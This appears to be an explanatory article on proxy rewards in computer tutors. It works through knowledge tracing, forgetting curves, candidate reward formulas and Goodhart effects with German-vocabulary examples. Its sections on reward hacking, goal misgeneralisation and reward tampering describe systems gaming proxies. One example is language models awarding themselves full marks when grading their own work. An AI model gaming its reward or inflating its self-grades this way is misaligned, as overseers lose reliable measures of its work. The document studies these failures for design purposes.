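# Proxy Rewards in Tutoring and Other Learning Systems: How They Go Wrong and How Designers Test Them

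## Rewards, proxies and models of the student

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that designers train a learning system to increase because they cannot easily measure what they want. For example, the designers of a language-learning app may want students to remember German vocabulary and grammar and use them together in sentences that are new to them. The app cannot observe this during a lesson, so the designers train it to increase the number of flashcards a student answers correctly. The student's German often improves as that number rises, but not always.

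Computer tutors are convenient for studying the problem because researchers can examine both the goal and the measure. A curriculum lists what students should learn, and researchers can later use an independent exam to check whether students learned it. The same problem arises when developers train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, on scores for their answers. Both cases use reinforcement learning.

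### A tutoring session as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system to make a series of decisions without telling it the correct one for each situation. The system acts and receives a number, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it more often makes decisions that lead to higher rewards.

In a twenty-minute session with German flashcards, the *state* is the situation when the tutor makes a decision. Ideally, it includes which words the student knows, how firmly, and how much time remains. The *action* is the tutor's next move, such as showing the card for *Gegend* ("region"). The student answers, the state changes a little, and the tutor receives a *reward*, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *policy* is the rule the tutor uses to choose its next action. "Show the word the student has gone longest without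 seeing" is a policy, and so is a neural network that maps a student's history to a card.

Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the standard form, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the session has three cards left. A tutor that starts with a hard word might get rewards of 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A tutor that starts with an easy word might get 1, 0 and 0 if the student misses the next two cards, for a return of 1. The first plan has the higher return even though the student gets the first card wrong. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so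 far, the action is what the model writes next, and the reward is typically a grade for the finished answer.

The idea of treating teaching this way is older than most of the vocabulary. Atkinson (1972), in *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, listed four things that a designer must supply before anyone can derive an optimal way to teach:

1. a model of the learning process;
2. a specification of the admissible instructional actions;
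3. a specification of the instructional objectives;
4. a measurement scale that assigns costs to the actions and payoffs to the achievement of the objectives.

Designers specify objectives and payoffs separately, and proxy rewards arise where the two differ. Atkinson thought costs and returns were fairly easy to specify for a short task but "virtually intractable over the long term". Even a short task leaves the designer with a choice of objectives. In calculations for one first-grade class, Atkinson divided a fixed amount of computer time to maximise the average reading score. The predicted average was 15% higher than with equal shares, but the variance was also roughly 15% higher because the fast learners gained more. When he required that the variance be no greater than it would have been without the computer lessons, the predicted gain shrank to 8% and variability fell by 6%. Atkinson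 preferred this second objective, though no school had yet tried it.

### Estimating what a student knows

The flashcard example included "which words the student knows" in the state, but a tutor can't observe this directly. It has only the student's answers, and she may correctly guess a word she has never learned or mistype one she has known for years. The tutor therefore has to estimate the state from her answers using a *student model*, a mathematical account of how a student learns, forgets and answers.

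The classic example is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built into its programming and mathematics tutors. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe it. The model breaks a subject into small rules, and each rule is either learned or unlearned. Four probabilities govern each rule:

- $p(L_0)$, that the student already knows the rule before the first exercise;
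- $p(T)$, that the student learns it at any one opportunity to use it;
- $p(G)$, the guess: a correct answer although the rule is unlearned;
- $p(S)$, the slip: a wrong answer although the rule is learned.

Take $p(L_0) = 0.4$, $p(T) = 0.2$, $p(G) = 0.2$ and $p(S) = 0.1$, and let the student answer correctly. The tutor first applies Bayes' theorem to ask how likely it is that she knew the rule already:

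$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.36}{0.48} = 0.75$$

It then adds the chance that she did not know the rule but learned it from this exercise: $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.80$. If she had answered wrongly, the same two steps would have given about 0.26. A second correct answer raises the estimate from 0.80 to about 0.96. The Carnegie Mellon tutors count a rule as mastered at 0.95, so with these numbers the tutor moves on after two correct answers in a row. The model does not allow for a student forgetting a rule she has learned.

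Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, tested whether such an estimate can be trusted. If the tutor brings every student to mastery, the number of exercises a student needed should not predict her score on a later quiz. In an earlier assessment the correlation was −0.52, so students who needed more exercises tended to score lower. After a revision of the model it was still −0.44, among 25 students. Some of that correlation might appear even with a sound model, since the quiz used a different coding environment and students may have prepared for it unequally. But Corbett and Anderson also raised the possibility that the tutor records a rule as learned when the student has learned a different rule that happens to give the same answers. For example, beginners in the programming language Lisp can get through the early exercises on simple lists with an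 everyday notion of what a list is, but that notion fails when lists start to contain other lists.

Forgetting-curve models estimate how memory fades over time, which knowledge tracing leaves out. In *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, Settles and Meeder (2016) used data from the language app Duolingo to estimate a half-life $h$ for each word in a student's memory, the time in which the probability of recall falls to one half. After $t$ days that probability is $2^{-t/h}$, so a word with a four-day half-life has a 0.25 probability of recall after eight days. The method replaced a cruder rule that, according to Duolingo's *how we learn how you learn*, doubled the half-life after each correct answer and halved it after each error. Other models use differently shaped curves. For example, *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026) uses a relative of the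 power law, with separate quantities for a memory's stability, its brittleness and the difficulty of the card.

A neural knowledge tracer replaces the hand-written equations with a neural network, which developers train on many students' answer histories to predict whether a given student will get a given item right. *KARL* (2024), a paper on flashcard scheduling, reported that such networks often led benchmarks on recorded data, but that there was no concrete evidence yet that they helped students in live use.

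A student model can also replace the student entirely. In the flashcard experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2018), the policy trained on a simulated learner. Each time the policy scheduled a review, the student model produced a right or wrong answer at random according to its recall probability, and the reward was simulated recall on a later test. Some designers go further and build the model into the reward, so any error in the model is also an error in the reward. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026), for example, counts the increase in an item's estimated half-life after a review as a gain in retention.

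### The goal, the proxy and the gap

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to bring about, whether or not they can measure it. The *true reward* is that goal written as a function that scores every outcome, and in most projects nobody can compute it. The *proxy reward* is the measurable quantity that training increases. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the intended goal.

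In Atkinson's best-known experiment, correct answers during study were a misleading proxy for later recall. Students studied 84 German words over 336 trials and took a test on all of them a week later. One group saw the words in random order, a second chose their own, and a third studied words chosen by a computer, which used a student model to pick the word most likely to pass into permanent memory if studied next. During the session, the random-order group gave the most correct answers and the model-guided group the fewest. A week later, the model-guided group translated 79% of the words correctly, the self-directed group 58% and the random-order group 38%. The ranking reversed because the random order kept repeating words students already knew, while the computer used the model to select words they didn't know.

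A designer who had rewarded correct answers during the session would have ranked the three policies exactly backwards. Nobody had trained a tutor on session accuracy, so no system had exploited anything. The misspecification was there all the same, because it is a relation between a measure and a goal and exists before any training begins. (The delayed test is a proxy too, if the goal is command of German. It is just a much better one.)

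*Divergence* occurs when the proxy reward rises over time while progress towards the intended goal stalls or falls. To detect it, designers need a *held-out measure*, a measure of the goal that they never use to train the policy or to choose between policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern found in several experiments, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Early agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that they will keep agreeing as training continues.

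*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the intended goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises current usage in nearly the same terms, and Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition that compares pairs of policies. For example, a tutor rewarded for session accuracy hacks its reward if it keeps showing *Hund* and *Haus* to a student who already knew both words. The tutor doesn't need to be cunning to do this, because easy cards bring high rewards and training makes whatever brings high rewards more common.

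### Failures with other causes

A misspecified reward is only one possible reason that a trained tutor teaches badly. Other faults need different remedies, so a designer needs to know which fault is present.

Suppose the reward is the student's score on a final exam, and the exam measures what the designers want. Every student in training is a beginner, and the most useful next exercise for a beginner is nearly always the easiest one. A policy of setting the easiest exercise then earns as much reward as a policy of setting the most useful one, and training may produce either. If it produces the first, the policy will drill advanced students on basics when they arrive. They will do poorly on the exam, and the reward function will correctly give a low reward, but the policy has already learned the wrong aim. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement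 Learning* (2021) gives the standard example, in which a game-playing system was trained on levels where a coin was always at the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the system still ran competently to the end of the level.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. Paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, which it could observe. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as an ordinary loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. A tutor that sent advanced students random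 exercises would also be showing a loss of capability.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that misgeneralisation becomes likely when training rarely includes situations that would distinguish the right aim from the wrong one. The remedy is to widen the training (here, by including some advanced students) rather than change the reward. Designers can check where the fault lies by computing the reward in the case that went wrong. If it is low, the reward function scored that case correctly and the policy is probably at fault, but if it is high, the reward function itself is at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults.

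A system may also be able to interfere with its own reward signal. For example, a tutor that marks its students' essays and receives the marks as its reward can increase that reward by teaching better or by marking more generously. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a similar setup with two small language models that graded their own work. If full marks always give the system a reward of 1, and honest work gives at most some $r < 1$, then awarding itself full marks yields at least $1 - r$ more reward, however the system discounts the future. The training results fit this argument. On one-sentence news summaries, a model whose reward was its own grade reached a reward of about 0.95 with a measured accuracy of about 0.05, while a model with an external reward reached about 0.20 on both. When the model graded itself but the grade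 did not affect its reward, its grades were still about 0.55 above accuracy, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence, and control of the reward added the rest.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call such interference *reward tampering*. The term covers changes to the reward function, to the feedback that trains it, and to the information it receives. It does not cover exploiting a reward that is badly chosen but intact. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward function can in principle fix exploitation, but tampering bypasses or alters the function. The essay tutor therefore needs an outside examiner rather than a more detailed marking scheme.

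The line between exploiting a poor reward and tampering is less clear than the definitions suggest. A tutor that shows the answer beside the question during a test is exploiting a poor reward if the reward is "the student answers correctly", but it is tampering if the test was supposed to measure what the student knows, because the result is no longer accurate. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction "somewhat imprecise" and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

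Finally, the optimiser may fail to maximise the reward it was given. Atkinson's model-guided tutor was meant to maximise the number of words in permanent memory at the end of the session. Finding the best policy would have meant evaluating every possible sequence of cards and answers over the remaining trials. That was too much for a large computer in 1972, so the tutor looked only one trial ahead. Simulations suggested that this shortcut came close to the best policy. If it had not, students would have learned fewer words than they could have, even though the reward was sound. The symptom of this failure is that some other policy scores higher on the proxy itself.

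Weak optimisation can also hide a bad reward. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short of the best, and that better optimisation often brings sudden changes in behaviour. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system is optimised for its proxy, and it can be raised through more training, a larger model or a wider search. A tutor rewarded for session accuracy may teach quite well while its search is too weak to find the trick of repeating known words. Upgrading the optimiser can then make the tutor teach worse, even though the reward hasn't changed.

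## Choosing what to reward: recall of items or mastery of the subject

Designers can judge a proxy reward only if they have first written down the intended goal as something a student either can or cannot do. "Command of German" is too vague for this. A usable version says who the student is, what she can do, when, and with what help:

> Three months after the course, a student who started with no German can write a short message, without a dictionary or hints, about an everyday situation she has not practised, and a German reader understands it on first reading.

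Without the words "three months after the course", a student could meet the statement by cramming, and without "she has not practised", she could meet it with a few memorised messages.

As a function, the goal looks like this:

$$V = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{success at task } k \text{ at time } T \text{, without help})$$

Here $k$ runs over the tasks the course is meant to prepare students for, $T$ is the date three months after the course ends, and $w_k$ is the importance of task $k$. Atkinson pointed out that topics within a curriculum often differ a lot in importance, so weighting them equally is itself a decision.

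A student with a high $V$ has *broad mastery*, which is lasting command of all the main concepts of a subject, including the ability to combine them and apply them to new problems. A tutor can't measure this during a lesson, but it can estimate *per-item recall*, the probability that a student answers a given item correctly, usually averaged over items. Several other candidate rewards fall between these two. In the table, $p_i$ is the student's current recall of item or concept $i$, $n$ is the number of items, and $S_k$ is the set of concepts that task $k$ requires.

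| Reward | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | Which items are weak, using items together, later forgetting |
| Sum of log recall | $\sum_i \ln p_i$ | New problems, later forgetting |
| Concepts above a threshold $c$ | $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i > c]$ | All progress that does not cross $c$ |
| Joint success | $\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in S_k} p_i$ | The difficulty of combining concepts, later forgetting |
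| Delayed recall | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(T)$ | Using items together, new problems |
| Time saved | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i - \lambda t$, for $t$ hours of study at a price $\lambda$ | Slow learning that the recall term does not register |
| Engagement | 1 if the student returns tomorrow, otherwise 0 | Learning |

### Two students, four concepts

Suppose a beginners' course teaches four concepts: basic vocabulary, verb endings, word order and the case system. Student A has recall of 0.95 on the first three and 0.25 on cases. Student B has 0.75 on all four. (Both are invented.)

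A has the higher mean recall, 0.775 to 0.750. The mean counts a difference of 0.1 the same wherever it occurs, so A's three leads of 0.20 together outweigh her deficit of 0.50 on cases.

The sum of logs is −1.54 for A and −1.15 for B, which reverses the order because a sum closer to zero is better. Logarithms fall steeply as a probability approaches zero, so A's recall of cases alone contributes −1.39, which is worse than B's total for all four concepts.

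Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2017) used both kinds of reward for a flashcard tutor in *Accelerating Human Learning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to a summary of the paper, 1cademy's *Formulation (Accelerating Human Learning with Deep Reinforcement Learning)*, one reward was the expected number of items recalled,

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(Z_i = 1 \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the student's state and $Z_i$ is 1 if she recalls item $i$. This is mean recall multiplied by $n$, so it ranks students in the same order when they study the same number of items. The other reward was for the likelihood of recalling *all* the items:

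$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(Z_i = 1 \mid s).$$

Adding the logs of the recall probabilities gives the log of their product. If the items are independent, that product is the probability that the student gets every item right, which is 0.214 for A and 0.316 for B. This equivalence holds for one student at one moment, but when designers average over many students, the log reward penalises a few very poor results more heavily than the average probability of recalling everything would.

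The choice of reward affects what a tutor does next. Suppose A's tutor has time either to raise her three strong concepts from 0.95 to 1.00 or to raise cases from 0.25 to 0.35. The first option adds 0.0375 to mean recall and the second adds 0.025, but on the log reward the first adds 0.15 and the second adds 0.34. A tutor trained on mean recall would therefore not work on cases, at least until it had no other option that raised mean recall more.

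A reward based on the log of recall probability gives large rewards for small gains at very low probabilities. Raising an item's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, more than raising another's from 0.25 to 1.00. The tutor may then spend its time on a word that the student will almost certainly still get wrong. The reward also becomes very sensitive to the student model's estimates of tiny probabilities. Designers can set a floor, for example by treating every probability below 0.05 as 0.05, but the tutor then gets no credit for progress below the floor.

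A count of concepts above 0.9 gives A three and B none. With the threshold at 0.7, A still has three and B has four, so the ranking depends on a threshold that the designers may have picked because it was a round number. Atkinson calculated the effect of a similar count in the first-grade reading class, counting pupils rather than concepts. Dividing computer time to maximise the number of pupils at grade level reduced variability by 10% compared with equal shares, but it lowered the predicted class average because it took time from the fast learners. That count narrowed the differences between pupils, while a count of concepts above 0.9 favours the more uneven of the two German students, because a threshold's effect depends on which pupils or concepts are within reach of it.

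### Tasks that need several concepts

None of these rewards directly scores a task like writing *Ich gebe dem Mann den Schlüssel* ("I give the man the key"), which requires vocabulary, a verb ending and two cases at once. To score such tasks, designers can multiply the recall probabilities of the concepts each task requires, then average the products over all tasks.

If every pair of concepts is an equally important task, there are six tasks. A's success probability is 0.9025 on the three pairs without cases and 0.2375 on the three with cases, for an average of 0.570. B's is 0.5625 on every pair, so A's average is still slightly higher. If each task instead combines three concepts, there are four tasks. A's success probability is then 0.857 on the one without cases and 0.226 on the other three, for an average of 0.384. B's is 0.422 on all four, so B's average is now higher.

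The order changes because tasks with more concepts are more likely to include A's weak one. It appears in a quarter of the single-concept tasks, half of the pairs and three quarters of the triples. B's chances also fall as tasks combine more concepts, but A's average falls faster.

Real tasks won't use all combinations equally often, so the weights $w_k$ should come from the goal statement rather than from an equal average over every combination. For example, if almost every sentence in the intended goal needs the case system, the relevant pairs are those that include it, and B leads by 0.5625 to 0.2375.

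Multiplying probabilities also assumes that a student's failures on different concepts are independent and that combining concepts adds no difficulty of its own. The ranking of A and B turns out to depend on the independence assumption:

- Suppose failures coincide as much as possible, because each student has good days and bad days. Her chance on a combination is then her chance on its weakest concept. B succeeds at any combination with probability 0.75, while A averages 0.60 on pairs and 0.425 on triples, so B leads on both.
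- Suppose failures never coincide. B then has 0.50 on pairs and 0.25 on triples. A averages 0.55 and 0.325, and she leads on both.

Designers can't determine which situation they are in from recall data for single concepts. They need students' answers to at least some tasks that combine concepts, and those answers will also show whether combining is hard in itself. For example, a student may know the word order and the case endings but lose track of one while attending to the other.

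Flashcard schedulers mostly avoid these questions by treating items as separate. A common design estimates the memory strength of each item and recommends the item whose strength is closest to a fixed value. *DAS3H* (2019), a paper on scheduling practice of skills, notes that this design is not directly suited to learning and remembering skills. In the German example, a student who reviews one dative sentence until she knows it by heart has high recall of that sentence but may still be unable to form the dative in another.

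### Rewarding an estimate and rewarding learning

The formulas so far treat $p_i$ as known. In a simulation, the tutor can read it from the student model. With a real student, the tutor has only an estimate, and how designers use that estimate matters.

The Carnegie Mellon tutors treat a rule as learned once the estimated probability that the student knows it reaches 0.95. Designers could turn this mastery criterion into a reward of 1 whenever an estimate rises above 0.95 and 0 otherwise. This reward can favour different exercises from a reward of 1 for every rule the student has actually learned, though the two seem similar.

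As before, the knowledge-tracing model uses a 0.2 chance of learning at each exercise, a 0.2 chance of a correct guess and a 0.1 chance of a slip. The lesson has time for one more exercise. The estimate is 0.94 for verb endings and 0.26 for the dative.

If the tutor sets the exercise on verb endings, the student answers correctly with probability $0.94 \times 0.9 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.858$. A correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.99, so the expected reward is 0.858. But the student probably knew verb endings already, so the chance that she learns them from this exercise is only $0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.012$.

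If the tutor sets the exercise on the dative, even a correct answer raises the estimate only to 0.69, so the reward is zero. But the chance that she learns the dative is $0.74 \times 0.2 = 0.148$, about twelve times the chance of learning from the other exercise. The threshold reward therefore favours the exercise that makes the tutor more certain, while a reward for learning would favour the dative exercise.

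Designers can remove this particular distortion by rewarding the sum of the estimates. If the student model is right, the expected rise in an estimate equals the probability that the student learns the rule, which gives 0.012 and 0.148 again. (They should also decide what happens when an estimate drops below 0.95 and rises again. A tutor that earns a new reward at each crossing can profit from going back and forth.)

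Summing the estimates doesn't help if the model is wrong. If some exercises offer only two answers, a student who doesn't know the rule guesses correctly half the time, but the model's guess probability might still be set to 0.2. With that setting, two correct answers in a row raise an estimate from 0.40 to about 0.96. A student who doesn't know the rule and learns nothing between the two exercises has a one in four chance of guessing both, compared with one in twenty-five if the model were right. A tutor that can choose the type of exercise could therefore raise either reward by picking the ones that are easiest to guess.

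### Learning that lasts

Present recall is also a poor guide to later recall. Suppose A crammed and B spread out her study, so that A's memories have a half-life of 3.5 days and B's have a half-life of 14 days. After a week, A's mean recall has fallen from 0.775 to 0.194 and B's from 0.750 to 0.530. A reward for recall at the end of the lesson would therefore put A ahead, even though B would be far ahead if the reward were for delayed recall.

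Designers can use the discount factor, $\gamma$, to set how much future recall counts. 1cademy notes that in the formulation of Reddy, Levine and Dragan, a small $\gamma$ encourages intensive studying while a larger one favours long-lasting learning. Recall twenty steps from now counts for 82% of its value when $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 12% when $\gamma = 0.9$, so with the smaller factor, keeping a word in memory that long adds little to the total reward.

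A more direct method is to reward only what the student will still know at the test. Atkinson's *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (1972) describes how he did this in the German experiment. His student model classifies each word as unknown, temporarily known or permanently known. The student translates a word correctly if it is in either known state. Studying a word can move it to a better state. An error on another word can return a temporarily known word to unknown, but permanently known words are not forgotten.

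Atkinson wanted to maximise the number of words translated correctly a week later, and he assumed that students would have forgotten every temporarily known word by then. The reward was therefore

$$R = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{word } i \text{ is permanently known at the end of the session}].$$

A temporarily known word earns nothing under this reward, even though the student gets it right whenever it comes up. A history of answers can help distinguish temporarily from permanently known words, since a single correct answer is equally likely for both. For example, suppose a word is equally likely to be temporarily or permanently known, and each error on another word has a 0.2 chance of dislodging it if it is temporary. The student makes five such errors and then translates the word correctly. A temporarily known word would survive all five errors with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, while a permanently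 known word would certainly survive, so the probability that the word is permanently known rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

This makes the reward depend heavily on the student model. Atkinson tested two tutors with the same reward but different models. One model had five parameters for each of the 84 words, which he estimated from a pilot study, and the other treated all words as equally difficult. On the delayed test, students scored 79% with the first model and 54% with the second, while students who chose their own words scored 58%. Even with a well-chosen reward, the tutor beat self-study only when its model accounted for differences in word difficulty.

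*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* separates acquiring a word from retaining it, and gives a reward for each:

$$r = (1 - p) + \beta\,(h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$$

Here $p$ is the student's estimated recall just before she studies the word, and $h$ is the half-life of her memory of it. The first term is the acquisition gain, which assumes that recall is perfect immediately after study. The second is the retention gain, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts relative to the first. If a word has a half-life of four days and the student reviews it after eight, $p$ is 0.25 and the acquisition gain is 0.75. If the review lengthens the half-life to seven days and $\beta$ is 0.1, the retention gain adds 0.3, for a total of 1.05.

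The acquisition term counts every gain but never subtracts what the student forgets in between. A word that she forgets and relearns five times can produce more acquisition reward than a word she learns once and keeps. If the reward were instead the change in recall at every moment, with forgetting counted as negative, the changes would add up to final recall minus initial recall, and relearning would add no extra reward.

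The retention term counters this by rewarding reviews that make memories last. In one simulated 28-day course, a version of the tutor without the term had introduced 326 words by day 7, compared with 288 for the full version. It then had to spend much of the second half of the course on words the simulated learner had forgotten. By the end, it had covered 691 words, with a test score of 51.8, compared with 781 words and a score of 63.2 for the full version. The comparison used a single simulated learner whose memory followed the same half-life equation as the reward, so it shows that the term works within the model but not how much a real student would gain.

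### The price of study time

All else being equal, more review improves recall. A designer who rewards recall without penalizing time therefore encourages endless review, unless something else limits the session. In the four-concept example, A's lead in mean recall is 0.025. If B had reached her mean recall with one hour less study than A, any penalty above 0.025 per hour would give B the higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* pursues a similar goal in online courses, aiming for high learning gains from fewer assigned materials.

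Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, put the price on reviews and worked out the best schedule exactly. They minimise a loss, which is a reward with its sign reversed. For one item at any moment it is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,u^2,$$

where $m$ is the probability of recall, $u$ is the rate of review and $q$ is the price. Under an exponential forgetting curve, the best policy has a remarkably simple form:

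$$u^* = \frac{1 - m}{\sqrt{q}}$$

The review rate should rise in proportion to the probability that the student has forgotten the item. Tabibian and colleagues call the resulting scheduler MEMORIZE. With $q = 4$ and time in days, an item with a recall probability of 0.95 gets 0.025 reviews per day, and an item with a recall probability of 0.25 gets 0.375, fifteen times as many. Student A's tutor would concentrate on the case system. Because the loss squares each gap in recall, it also penalizes one large gap more than several small ones. The recall part of the loss, summed over the four concepts, is 0.285 for A and 0.125 for B, so B does better.

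Nothing in psychology fixes the value of $q$. Designers can simulate the schedule and adjust $q$ until it produces the amount of practice they want. They can also set a different $q$ for each item to favour some over others. The derivation for several items assumes that reviewing one item does not affect the others, but Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge that real items may depend on one another.

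The squared gap in MEMORIZE protects weak items, but a reward that counts recalled items does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* used simulated flashcard learners and rewarded recall on a later test. The trained policy beat MEMORIZE by a large margin on that test with the same number of reviews, partly by concentrating on less difficult items. This is a sensible response to the reward when time is short, because an easy word takes fewer reviews than a hard one and counts just as much. Whether it is a good way to teach depends on which words are hard. A student loses little by missing rare nouns but a great deal by missing common irregular verbs, and the test average won't show that loss.

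Time matters in another way when students are free to leave. A reward of 1 for each day that a student comes back is easy to collect, and it is entirely silent on whether she learned anything. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* uses engagement differently. It replaces the fixed discount factor with the estimated probability $p_{\text{eng}}$ that the student continues after the current item:

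$$Q = r + p_{\text{eng}} \times (\text{expected value of future learning})$$

$Q$ is the value of choosing that item now. Suppose future learning is worth 10 if the student continues. A hard word with a learning gain of 0.8 and a 0.90 chance that she continues has a value of 9.8, and an easy word with a gain of 0.1 and a 0.99 chance has a value of 10.0, so the tutor picks the easy word. Near the end of the course, when future learning is worth only 5, the hard word's value is 5.3 and the easy word's is 5.05, so the tutor picks the hard word. Keeping the student is valuable only because she can still learn more, whereas a separate bonus for returning would still reward the tutor after she had learned everything in the course. The calculation still depends on the learning measure inside $r$ and on a model that can predict when people give up.

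### When per-item recall is a good choice

Per-item recall is popular despite everything it leaves out, largely for practical reasons. Each of Atkinson's students had 336 trials but only one delayed test. If the only reward is the score on that test, a training algorithm needs data from many students to work out which of the 336 decisions deserve credit. A reward after every answer gives it far more feedback. Recall is also easy to measure, since a computer can mark a one-word translation instantly, while marking the message in the goal statement requires a German reader and a three-month wait.

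For vocabulary, recall is also fairly close to the goal. Knowing *Gegend* is useful whether or not the student knows *Gipfel* ("summit"), and learning one has little effect on the other. If the four concepts in the example of students A and B were instead four sets of 250 nouns, A would know about 775 words and B about 750. Unless the weak set contained especially important words, A would have the slightly better vocabulary, and mean recall would rank the two correctly. The log reward would put B ahead for no good reason.

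Classroom results support using item-level models for this kind of material. Lindsey et al. had 179 students practise ten chapters with a flashcard tutor over a semester. With study time held equal, personalised review raised retention on a cumulative exam by 16.5% over massed study, in which students concentrate on one block of material at a time, and by 10.0% over a spaced schedule that was the same for everyone. Students took the exam after the semester ended, so the gain was more than a short-lived effect of practice.

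The evidence for MEMORIZE is weaker. Tabibian and colleagues used Duolingo records with about 5.2 million user-word pairs after filtering. Users often ignored the recommended review times, so some review histories happened to resemble MEMORIZE, while others resembled a uniform schedule or one that waits until recall falls to a threshold. Words whose reviews most resembled MEMORIZE generally had lower forgetting rates. But users chose when to study, the data covered only two weeks, and the outcome was again recall of individual words. This result supports rewarding recall in a vocabulary app, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same users could write a letter in the language they were studying.

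Most language courses teach vocabulary and grammar together, so their designers may want to reward mean recall for the words and joint success for the grammar. To add the two into one reward, they have to decide how much weight each gets, such as how many learned nouns should count as much as mastering the dative.

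## When optimising a proxy damages the goal

Training a tutor on a proxy reward makes the highest-scoring actions more common, including some that used to be rare. As a result, a proxy that tracked learning well in lessons taught under the old policy can fail under the new one. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

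### A tutor with three actions

Suppose a student is stuck on a German sentence. The tutor can set a simpler exercise, explain the grammar or give the answer. The proxy reward is the probability that her next answer is correct. The true reward is her learning gain, meaning the rise in her probability of solving a similar problem a week later. The *base policy* is the tutor's policy before any optimisation. All the numbers in this example are invented.

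| Action | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an exercise | 45% | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Explain | 50% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Give the answer | 5% | 1.0 | 0 |

Under the base policy, the average proxy reward is 0.565 and the average learning gain is 0.065. When each action is weighted by how often the policy takes it, the correlation between proxy reward and learning gain is about 0.48, which many designers would find encouraging. But the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives the answer, which raises the proxy reward to 1 and reduces the learning gain to 0.

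The damage may not appear at once. Suppose the tutor draws $n$ candidate actions at random from the base policy and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger $n$ means more optimisation pressure.

| Candidates | Exercise | Explain | Answer | Proxy reward | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.565 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 14% | 0.705 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.820 | 0.060 |
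| 50 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 0.977 | 0.008 |

Students learn a fifth more with three candidates than under the base policy, because exercises have mostly replaced explanations, but with ten candidates they learn less than under that policy. A designer who tested only one and three candidates would have good evidence that more optimisation helps.

Whether learning improves at first also depends on the search method. A search that shifted probability directly from explaining to giving the answer would raise the proxy and lower learning at every step.

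The rare action, giving the answer, is the only source of trouble here. If the base policy had never given the answer, the data would contain only exercises and explanations, and the correlation would be 1. But the data would contain no evidence of what happens when a new policy starts giving answers.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could rule out such failures altogether. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

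$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and harms the goal. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*. The tutor's proxy is hackable, since switching from exercises to answers is a change of exactly this kind.

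Lowering the score for giving the answer from 1 to 0 doesn't stop the proxy from being hackable, even though it puts the proxy rewards in the same order as the learning gains: 0.7 for setting an exercise, 0.4 for explaining and 0 for giving the answer. A policy that always explains has a higher proxy reward than one that flips a coin between setting an exercise and giving the answer (0.40 versus 0.35), but a lower learning gain (0.04 versus 0.05). To remove every reversal of this kind, the designer would have to score explanations at exactly 0.28, which is 40% of the score for an exercise, because an explanation produces 40% as much learning.

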